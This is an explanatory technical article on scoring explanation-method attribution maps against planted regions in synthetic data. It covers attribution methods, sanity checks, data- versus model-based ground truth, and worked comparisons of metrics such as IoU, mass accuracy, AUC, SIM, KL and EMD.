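# Scoring Explanations Against a Known Ground Truth: Attribution Maps and Planted Regions in Synthetic Data

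## Attribution maps and two meanings of a correct explanation

An attribution map scores each feature of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and the map is a heatmap laid over the picture. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make trained models' decisions understandable, have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which produce such a map from a model and an input. The methods often disagree about the same prediction, and for a network trained on ordinary photographs, there is no known correct answer to check them against. One way to get a known answer is to build data whose informative region is known, train a model on that data, and score each map by its agreement with the region.

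### What the methods compute

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) considered a network that scores a photograph for each of a thousand classes, such as "cow", and asked which pixels most influence a given class's score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would measure its pixel's influence. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. The resulting gradient map is bright wherever a small change to a pixel would change the cow score a lot.

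The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and it can be close to zero where the score has levelled off. Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), therefore starts from a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

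The attributions then add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the output, but by passing the class score backwards one layer at a time and keeping the total constant. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarser than the image but closer to the meaning of its content. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, drops the negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

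Three other common methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME, as Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear regression to the copies nearest the original. The regression's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP approximates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the change in the output when the feature joins a group of the other features, averaged over the possible groups.

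One attribution map may show a derivative at a point, another a share of a total, and another the effect of covering part of the input, so two maps can disagree without either being wrong. Most maps also don't measure cause and effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that gradient-based methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that these are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

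### Why a convincing map proves little

A map can trace the outline of the cow even when the method is insensitive to what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several methods with that of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, and found some of them strikingly similar. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map however many layers they randomised. With Integrated Gradients, a bird in the photograph stayed recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions lost their relation to the original almost immediately. In another test, they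 trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a network could only memorise its training images, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed.

These tests can only rule methods out. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats passing them as the bare minimum for any explanation method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does very well on them. Maps score better when they are less similar before and after randomisation, and two unrelated noise patterns are about as dissimilar as maps can be, so noise improves a method's score. Randomising from the top of the network down causes a second problem. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a stretch of smooth lake, no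 set of upper layers can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation, and the tests count this similarity against the method. In the same work, Guided Backpropagation, which does badly under randomisation, clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered up image regions. Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes on purpose-built tasks with several objects per image.

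A seemingly more direct test deletes the pixels that a map scores highest. If the map is right, the prediction should collapse. But an image full of grey holes is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network met in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. Networks that they trained afresh on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information to recognise most of them.

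Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after removing features, a method they called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), and tried it on artificial data with sixteen features, of which only four were informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones began to disappear. Retraining is a real improvement, but Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that the retrained network is no longer the one whose decision the map was supposed to explain. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Processing a map afterwards, without consulting the model or the data, can often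 improve its score, even though it cannot add information about the model. They traced the gain to a bias toward blurry maps.

Researchers could not compare an attribution map directly with what was important to the model, so they used these tests instead. Hooker and colleagues noted that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

### The cow and the grass

The object itself is an obvious candidate for the missing answer. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with some success. A map that locates a cow is useful, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on the cow to classify the image. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a commercial image tagger's output for three photographs of cows. The tagger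 returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture, but for one on a beach its top five labels described water, sand and the outdoors, and included no animal.

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, no other animal does, and the network has learned to detect only grass. It classifies all such photographs correctly. Where should the attribution map be bright?

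Suppose that grass appears in every image of a cow in a dataset and in no other images, and that a network trained on this data detects cows from the grass alone. The data-based ground truth is the set of features statistically related to the label in the data. It includes both the cow and the grass, since either is enough to predict the label. The model-based ground truth is the set of features that influence this network's output. It includes only the grass, because removing the cow from the image would not change the score. A person asked to mark the relevant pixels would probably outline only the cow. A map that highlights the grass is therefore right about the model, incomplete as an account of the data, and wrong by the person's outline. A map that highlights the cow could lead a developer to believe that the network recognizes cows when it relies on the background.

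Researchers have built benchmarks on both definitions. *GECOBench* (2024) uses the data-based one. Its sentences differ between classes only in their grammatically gendered words, so only those words carry the label. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the two definitions and choose the model-based one, even where the model relies on spurious correlations. The same choice arises within attribution methods. SHAP has to supply values for the features it leaves out of a group, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A method that is "true to the model" queries the model on any combination of values, however unrealistic, while one that is "true to the data" fills in values that are likely given the rest of the input.

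The two ground truths coincide when a model uses all the informative features and no others, and high accuracy does not guarantee that. In an experiment from *AttributionLab* (2023), each image had informative objects in the centre and at the edge, but the network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. The opposite mismatch occurs when a model uses a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the label but helps the model subtract noise from another feature.

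### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave a related distinction the names the field usually uses. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In the cow example, a map that highlights the grass is faithful, while one that highlights the cow is plausible. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

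Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would be unfaithful to the model.

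Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines also exclude reference answers supplied by people, such as an annotator's outline of a cow, because these record what a model ought to do rather than what it does. A planted region, the part of a synthetic input where the designer put the information that determines the label, is easier to justify as a reference answer because it is a fact about the data and not an opinion. But it tests faithfulness only if the model uses the region, so evaluators have to check that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions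 and can give different results.

### From toy images to sixteen designs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made the early planted images for *Right for the Right Reasons*. They wanted to train networks to avoid misleading features, rather than to score explanations, and needed data where those features were known. Their Toy Color images are 5 × 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ; in the other, neither rule holds. Either rule is enough to classify the images, but gradient and LIME maps both highlighted the corners across repeated runs. The network learned the other rule only when the researchers penalised it for using the corners. A mask over both groups of pixels would therefore correctly mark what distinguishes the classes but overstate what the network used without the penalty.

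For their second dataset, Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. The network's accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, so it had relied heavily on the squares. A later review gives the digit as the correct region for an attribution map to highlight, but a map that is faithful to this network has to show the square.

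In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017; conference version 2019), Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars introduced a dataset of synthetic flowers that they believed was the first made specifically for evaluating visual explanations. In the simpler version, the colour of one fixed part of the plant determines which of six classes the image belongs to. In the harder version, the class depends on both the colour and which part has it. A mask marks the relevant part. In 2020, Amiri and colleagues did something similar for tabular data, generating labels from equations such as an invented rule for approving loans.

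In *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) count sixteen such designs for images alone by February 2026, most of them published without a survey of the earlier ones. They sort the designs by how the designer defines the ground truth.

Twelve of the sixteen use what the review calls identity. The designer trains a model to detect whether some element is present, and expects the attribution to fall on that element. The flowers are one example. Such a design usually yields a yes-or-no mask, which shows where a map should put its weight but not how much weight each part deserves. The mask also describes the data, so drawing conclusions about the model requires a further argument that the network relied on the element and on nothing else. One of the twelve avoids this problem by using a classifier that its designers wrote themselves,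 which responds only to a single pattern.

Three designs set the importance of the elements in advance, through a rule that relates them to the label. In one, the network must determine whether the circles in an image cover more area than the squares, so pixels of circles should receive positive attributions and pixels of squares negative ones. In another, a formula gives each kind of shape its own weight. The review describes the third inconsistently, as photographs with pasted objects in its text but as a set of stacked digit images in its table. These designs can expose errors of sign or size that a yes-or-no mask would miss, but they still assume that the network has learned the designer's rule rather than a shortcut that gives the same labels.

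The remaining design, a set of computer-drawn birds called FunnyBirds, relies on intervention. Its designers remove one part $S_j$, such as a wing, and take the change in the model's output as the importance of that part:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Because the birds are drawn, removing a wing leaves no hole in the picture, which avoids much of the trouble with deleted pixels. The result is evidence about the network itself, even if the network didn't learn what the designer intended. However, the formula assumes one particular definition of importance, the same one that occlusion uses. If the network can recognise the species from either the beak or the wings alone, removing just one of them changes nothing, so the formula scores both zero.

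## How agreement with a known region is scored

To score an attribution map, researchers compare it with a mask that marks the planted region. They have at least eight common formulas for this, many of them borrowed from object detection and from studies of where people look in pictures, and these formulas can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. A 4 × 4 image is enough to show it. Suppose the four central pixels are the planted square, and two attribution methods produce these maps:

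$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&8&0.2&0.4\\0&0.2&0.2&0.4\\0&0.4&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4\\0.4&1&1&0.4\\0.4&1&1&0.4\\0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Most of the attribution in Map A falls on a single pixel of the planted square. Map B highlights the whole square but also shows faint attribution across the rest of the image.

### The highest pixel and the thresholded map

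*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies on the object. Maps A and B both score hits. The result for a dataset is the share of maps that do. The pointing game needs little processing of the maps, but the score depends only on that one pixel, so a map can leave out most of the region or scatter attribution across the background and still score a hit.

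Maps in which several pixels tie for the highest value need an extra rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts a tie as a hit if at least one of the tied pixels lies in the mask, so a completely uniform map always scores a hit. For maps made only of zeros and ones, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) adds up several maps of different sizes and blurs the sum.

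Intersection over union (IoU) takes the whole region into account. The evaluator keeps the set $T$ of pixels above some threshold and compares it with the mask $R$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|T\cap R|}{|T\cup R|}$$

The IoU score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed planted pixels and surplus background pixels lower it. With the threshold at half of each map's maximum, map A keeps one pixel and scores 0.25, while map B keeps exactly the square and scores 1. With the threshold at 2% of the maximum, map A keeps seven pixels, including the whole square, and scores 4/7, or 0.57. Map B now keeps all sixteen pixels and scores 0.25, so the ranking reverses. Arras and colleagues object that IoU gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, even though a network may need only part of it.

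Two scores related to IoU are also in use. The pixel F1 score is $2|T\cap R|/(|T|+|R|)$, which equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so it always ranks two maps of the same image in the same order as IoU. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the thresholded map correctly classifies as inside or outside the region. It is a poor score for small regions, because a map that marks nothing still gets 12 of the 16 pixels right in the example. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports all three scores, and pixel accuracy differs least between the methods.

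### Shares, ranks and the ROC curve

Arras and colleagues proposed two scores that need no threshold. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}a_i}{\sum_{i}a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, taken as non-negative. Map A scores 8.6/9.8, or 0.88, and map B scores 4/8.8, or 0.45. The formula penalises only attribution outside the mask, so a map with all its attribution on one planted pixel would get the maximum score of 1.

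Mass accuracy can give a score of 1 to a map that leaves out some of the planted pixels. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark of images with planted shapes, count this as an advantage, because a network may solve the task with only some of those pixels, and a map that is faithful to the network should not lose marks for leaving out the others. The drawback is that a map can also score 1 when it leaves out pixels the network does use.

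Mass accuracy goes by several names. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, calls the share of positive attribution inside the annotated boxes "energy pointing". *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the share outside the mask as a false positive attribution rate, which equals one minus mass accuracy. The same name can also refer to different formulas. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses "attribution mass ratio" for two different quantities, only one of which is measured against a known answer, and warns readers not to compare them.

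For a mask of $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scored pixels that lie inside the mask. Clark and colleagues call the same quantity precision. The four highest pixels of map A are the planted pixel at 8 and the three background pixels at 0.4, so it scores 0.25. Map B scores 1. Because the list is exactly as long as the mask, each planted pixel left out of the list means one background pixel is included, so the score doesn't separate the two errors. Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels, not their values, so map B would still score 1 if its background were at 0.99. For the same reason, a few extreme values outside the mask hardly affect rank accuracy, though they can greatly reduce mass accuracy. Arras and colleagues give this as the reason mass accuracy varied more from image to image in their results.

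The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also depends only on the order of the pixels' scores. The evaluator gradually lowers a threshold and plots the share of planted pixels above it against the share of background pixels above it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted pixel outscores a randomly chosen background pixel, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 12 = 48 such pairs. Map A ranks the planted pixel higher in 39 of them, for an AUC of 0.81, and map B does so in all 48, for an AUC of 1.

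When the planted region is small, AUC can be high even if the highest-scoring pixels all lie outside it. For example, a map of a 224 × 224 image might give its 500 highest scores to background pixels and its next 500 to the 500 planted pixels. Its rank accuracy is 0, but its AUC is 0.99 because each planted pixel still outscores 49,176 of the 49,676 background pixels.

### The map and the mask as distributions

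The remaining scores treat both the map and the mask as distributions. They scale the map so that its values $P_i$ sum to 1, and give each of the $K$ planted pixels a target value $Q_i$ of $1/K$. Researchers who predict eye movements have long used such measures, and *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how they behave.

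The similarity score (SIM), or histogram intersection, adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_i\min(P_i,Q_i)$$

SIM runs from 0 to 1. In map A, the strongest pixel holds 82% of the attribution, but only 25% counts, because that is the pixel's target share. Map A scores 0.31 and map B scores 0.45. Against a flat mask, SIM can never exceed mass accuracy. As Bylinskii and colleagues observed, SIM tends to penalise omissions more than surplus attribution. For example, a map that spreads all its attribution evenly over two of the four planted pixels scores 0.5. A map that covers all four evenly falls to 0.5 only if it also gives each of four background pixels the same attribution as each planted pixel.

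Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) starts at 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

For a flat mask it splits into two parts. Write $m$ for the mass accuracy and $p_i$ for pixel $i$'s share of the attribution inside the mask. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac{1}{m}+\frac1K\sum_{i\in R}\ln\frac{1/K}{p_i}$$

The $\ln(1/m)$ term penalizes attribution outside the mask, and the sum penalizes unevenness inside it. Map B's penalty is 0.79, all of it for attribution outside the mask. Map A's penalty is 1.58, with 0.13 for attribution outside the mask and 1.45 for unevenness. A uniform map's penalty is ln 4, or 1.39, so by this measure map A is worse than a map with no information in it.

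If a planted pixel has a value of exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. Programs avoid this by adding a tiny constant, but the size of the constant then largely determines the score. The benchmark maintained by Bylinskii and colleagues uses about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and with that constant, one zero among four planted pixels adds roughly 8.7 to the divergence. Zeros cause the same problem with real eye movements. When the same researchers used one person's gaze to predict where other people would look, the divergence was 6.19, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map, because one person looks at too few places. By AUC, that person's gaze was a much better predictor than the uniform map, scoring 0.80 to 0.50.

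None of the scores so far depends on how far from the region the misplaced attribution lies. The earth mover's distance (EMD) does. It is the least work that turns the map into the mask, where work means the amount moved times the distance:

$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{f}\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. EMD penalizes attribution just outside the mask lightly and attribution in a far corner heavily, so a slightly misplaced mask has little effect on the score. The penalty for missed pixels is also small when the region is small compared with the image, since the attribution only has to move within the region. Clark and colleagues found that a map covering part of a planted shape did well on EMD, while a map that traced only the outline did worst of the four patterns they tried.

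Clark and colleagues turn the distance into a score by dividing it by the longest distance in the image and subtracting the result from 1. In the 4 × 4 example, this gives 0.82 for map A, 0.85 for map B and 0.80 for a uniform map. Without the uniform map's score for comparison, 0.8 would look like a good score.

| Score | Range | Map A | Map B | Uniform map | Cost of missed planted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
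| Pointing game | miss or hit | hit | hit | depends on the rule for ties | none |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | yes |
| Mass accuracy | 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.25 | none |
| Rank accuracy | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 on average, with random tie-breaking | yes |
| AUC | 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 | yes |
| SIM | 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | yes |
| KL (lower is better) | 0 upwards | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.39 | very high |
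| EMD in pixel widths (lower is better) | 0 to 4.24 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.85 | depends on distance |

Such reversals also occur with real methods. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, ranked thirteen attribution methods on images of simple shapes over a striped background. Guided Backpropagation ranked first by EMD but seventh by SIM, while Grad-CAM ranked sixth by EMD but second by SIM. They attributed the disagreement to faint noise in areas that should have been blank, which lowers SIM much more than EMD. Only LRP ranked in the top two on both measures.

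SIM, KL and EMD also work when the ground truth is graded, with some parts of the input more important than others. In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use SIM and KL for this, along with a version of AUC that they chose to reduce the effect of centre bias. Centre bias is the tendency of important things to lie in the middle of a picture. This version of AUC may not reduce its effect. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, it samples its comparison pixels uniformly from the image, while the version that corrects for centre bias takes them from places where people looked in other images.

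### What an uninformative map scores

A uniform map gives every one of the image's $N$ pixels the same value $c$. Its mass accuracy for a mask of $K$ pixels is therefore

$$\frac{Kc}{Nc}=\frac{K}{N}$$

which is the mask's share of the image. Random positive noise has the same score on average, since no pixel is more likely than another to get a high value. Map B's 0.45 is 1.8 times this chance level in the example. With a mask over half the image, 0.45 would be below chance, and with a mask over 1% of it, 45 times chance. An average of raw scores over images with large and small regions therefore says little, and neither does a comparison between two benchmarks with masks of different sizes.

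One correction is to compare averages per pixel instead of totals. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides the mean attribution outside an object's bounding box by the mean attribution inside it. A uniform map scores 1 whatever the size of the box, while map A scores 0.05 and map B scores 0.40. The paper used this ratio to measure how much a classifier relies on context, which assumes that the attribution method is accurate. In a benchmark with planted regions, a high ratio would count against the attribution method instead, which assumes that the classifier relies on the planted region.

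Another common correction divides a score by its chance level, which isn't always $K/N$. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps out per beat. Their score was the share of the thresholded attribution inside an expert's outline of the left ventricle. They measured chance by putting random maps through the same steps as the real ones, with the same 7 × 7 grid and threshold. Chance was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. One network scored 4.20 times chance on adults and 4.71 times on children.

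Even these multiples are hard to compare, because their maximum depends on the chance level. A map with all of its attribution inside the mask scores about 6 times chance for adults and about 8 times chance for children, so part of the apparent advantage on children may come from the higher maximum. The rescaled score $(s-c)/(1-c)$, where $s$ is the original score and $c$ is the chance level, is always 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect map. After rescaling, maps A and B have mass accuracies of 0.84 and 0.27.

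A multiple of chance also doesn't measure how much a network relies on the region. Han and Kim compared two networks that scored 3.55 and 4.20 times chance on adults, a gap of 18%. They then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. This changed the higher-scoring network's prediction six times as much as replacing a control region of equal size did, and the other network's prediction only twice as much.

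Uniform and random maps are the weakest baselines. A map can beat them without any information about the model if it reflects where objects usually are or what the image looks like, so evaluators need controls for both. For position, they can use a blob in the centre of every image. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre succeeded in the pointing game 69.5% of the time on one set of photographs, compared with 68.1% for LRP on one of the three networks. The centre's success rate fell to 42.6% on images with small objects and at least one distracting object. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports the same weakness on ImageNet and makes the game harder by keeping the area that holds a fixed percentage of the total attribution, not just the peak. In the 4 × 4 example, the square is always in the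 middle, so a blob of the right size would get a perfect score. Designers of synthetic datasets can remove most of the blob's advantage by placing the planted region at random.

Bylinskii and colleagues add a control that doesn't assume where the bias lies. They score each image against a map from a different image, so any agreement must come from patterns that the images share.

Clark and colleagues use the Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters, and the input image with its negative values removed, as baselines for image content. All three respond to a bright or sharply outlined planted shape without access to the network. Another baseline is uniform random noise. On some of the tasks, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method.

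### Negative attribution

The scores above need non-negative maps, but many methods also produce negative values, meant as evidence against the class. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built scores that use both signs. Their inputs are mosaics of four photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. They sort the attribution into four totals, using the size of the negative values:

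- true positives ($tp$), positive attribution on the target photographs
- false positives ($fp$), positive attribution on the other photographs
- false negatives ($fn$), negative attribution on the target photographs
- true negatives ($tn$), negative attribution on the other photographs

The usual scores for classifiers follow from these. Precision is $tp/(tp+fp)$, which is mass accuracy for the positive part of the map. Sensitivity is $tp/(tp+fn)$, specificity is $tn/(tn+fp)$, and accuracy is $(tp+tn)$ divided by the sum of all four. Suppose a map puts +6 and −2 on the target photographs, and +1 and −3 on the others. Its precision is 6/7, or 0.86, and its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 0.75. If an evaluator takes absolute values first, the map's mass accuracy is 8/12, or 0.67. The −2 then raises the score and the −3 lowers it, the reverse of their effect on the signed scores.

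Precision has a chance level of 0.5 here because the target fills half the mosaic. Sensitivity and specificity depend heavily on the balance of positive and negative values. A map with +1 on every pixel has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, although it contains no information. Fresz and colleagues saw much the same pattern with B-cos, a type of network that produces its own attribution maps. Its precision was high, but its specificity was near 0 because its maps had hardly any negative values. Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad produced no negative values, so they could receive only a precision score. Fresz and colleagues concede that a map with attribution on one pixel could get perfect scores.

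The definition of a true negative also assumes that the rest of the image contains evidence for some other class. This is reasonable for a mosaic, but if a shape is planted on an uninformative background, negative attribution to the background is as wrong as positive attribution, and signed scores would count it as correct. The sign of an attribution is easier to judge when the designer has fixed the correct sign in advance, as in the task of comparing the areas of circles and squares that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe in their review.

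### Choices made before scoring

Evaluators process the raw maps before scoring them, and this processing can change the result as much as the choice of formula does.

One such step is handling negative values. Clark and colleagues take absolute values, as does *Attribution Through the Decoder*, on the grounds that the test concerns the attribution's location, not its direction. *READ* counts only positive attribution in its energy pointing score, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also sets negative values to zero.

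Colour images have three attribution values per pixel, which evaluators have to pool into one. If a pixel has +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, the sum is 0 but the largest absolute value is 3. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* uses the largest absolute value for gradient maps, and reports worse results with the mean. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling and used the best one for each attribution method. Some of the ten square the values, which raises the mass accuracy of any map whose peaks are inside the known region. Squaring every value in the 4 × 4 example raises the mass accuracy of map A from 0.88 to 0.99 and that of map B from 0.45 to 0.68, but doesn't change rank accuracy or AUC.

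Multiplying all of a map's values by the same number doesn't change its mass accuracy, but subtracting a constant can. Fresz and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value, which leaves their scores unchanged. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and then applies min-max scaling, which subtracts the map's minimum and divides by its range. In map B, this lowers the background from 0.4 to 0 and raises the mass accuracy from 0.45 to 1. Map A already has a minimum of 0 and stays at 0.88, so the ranking of the two maps reverses. The effect should be small for noisy gradient maps, which nearly always have some pixel close to zero, and larger for smooth maps with a raised background.

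*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values, blurs the maps, scales them to the 99th percentile, applies a cutoff there and widens the masks by 2 mm before computing mass accuracy. The blurring and wider masks reduce the penalty for attribution just outside the true boundary, but wider masks also raise the chance level. Capping the highest values can also change the score. If an evaluator reduces the 8 in map A to 0.4, the next-highest value, map A's mass accuracy falls to 0.45, the same as map B's.

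For scores that need a threshold, the evaluator has to choose one. *READ* keeps the top 25% of the attribution map for its IoU, and Han and Kim keep the top 30%. To draw boxes around objects, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* sets the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean and tunes that multiple for each method on separate images. The best multiple was 5 for the gradient and 1 for LRP. Using a single threshold for all methods would have favoured some of them by accident, but tuning requires images with known answers, which a user of the method normally won't have.

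Grad-CAM and similar methods can produce maps as coarse as 7 × 7, which are then enlarged to the size of the image. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. If the planted region is a 16 × 16 square inside one cell, a map that puts all its attribution on that cell has a mass accuracy of at most 0.25, and smooth interpolation spreads the attribution further. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame misalignment from this enlargement for the poor results of such methods in their 2023 comparison. To make the pointing game fairer to coarse maps, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* adds a 15-pixel margin around each object. Han and Kim instead shrink the ventricle mask to the 7 × 7 grid and count a cell as part of the ventricle if the mask covers more than 20% of it.

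When the map is zero everywhere, mass accuracy becomes zero divided by zero. Arras and colleagues drop images for which Grad-CAM produces such a map. *Attribution Through the Decoder* adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so an empty map would score 0. Dropping the images favors a method that often produces empty maps, because those maps don't lower its average score.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to include inputs that the network classifies wrongly. A network that gave the wrong answer may have used something other than the planted region, and a faithful map of that error would then fall outside the mask and score poorly. Arras and colleagues used only correctly answered questions when they tuned the attribution methods, and Clark and colleagues keep only test images that every suitable classifier got right. The 2026 framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues needs this filter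 less because it derives the ground truth from changes in the model's own output, and they accept a time-series classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63. The class being explained matters for the same reason. Arras and colleagues explain the answer that the network gave, whereas in the original pointing game the map explains the correct label, whether or not the network would have chosen it.

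## Proofs in small cases: features a model uses that carry no information about the label

Scoring attribution against a mask of the planted region counts any attribution outside the region as an error. This is too strict if the model needs a feature outside the region. An example with only two features shows that even a perfect model can need one, and the example can be solved by hand, so there is no doubt about what the model computes.

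### A perfect model that subtracts noise

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor records the label plus noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The noise has a mean of zero and is independent of the label, so $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $y$. On its own, $x_1$ is a mediocre predictor: if the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 4, the sign of $x_1$ matches the label 69% of the time. But the model

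$$f(x)=x_1-x_2=(y+n)-n=y$$

is always right. The second feature is a suppressor variable. Since only $x_1$ has a statistical relation to the label, a mask based on the data contains only $x_1$.

The gradient of $f$ is (1, −1). Half of the attribution, in absolute value, falls on $x_2$, so the mass accuracy is 0.5, which is the chance level for a mask over one of two features. If the second sensor records the noise at half strength, the perfect model becomes $x_1-2x_2$, and the gradient's mass accuracy drops to 0.33.

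An activation pattern measures how each feature varies together with the model's output over the whole dataset:

$$a_j=\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,f(x))$$

For a linear model with weights $w$, this is the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by $w$. In the example,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,f)=\mathrm{Cov}(y+n,\,y)=1,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2,f)=\mathrm{Cov}(n,\,y)=0$$

The pattern is (1, 0), and its mass accuracy is 1.

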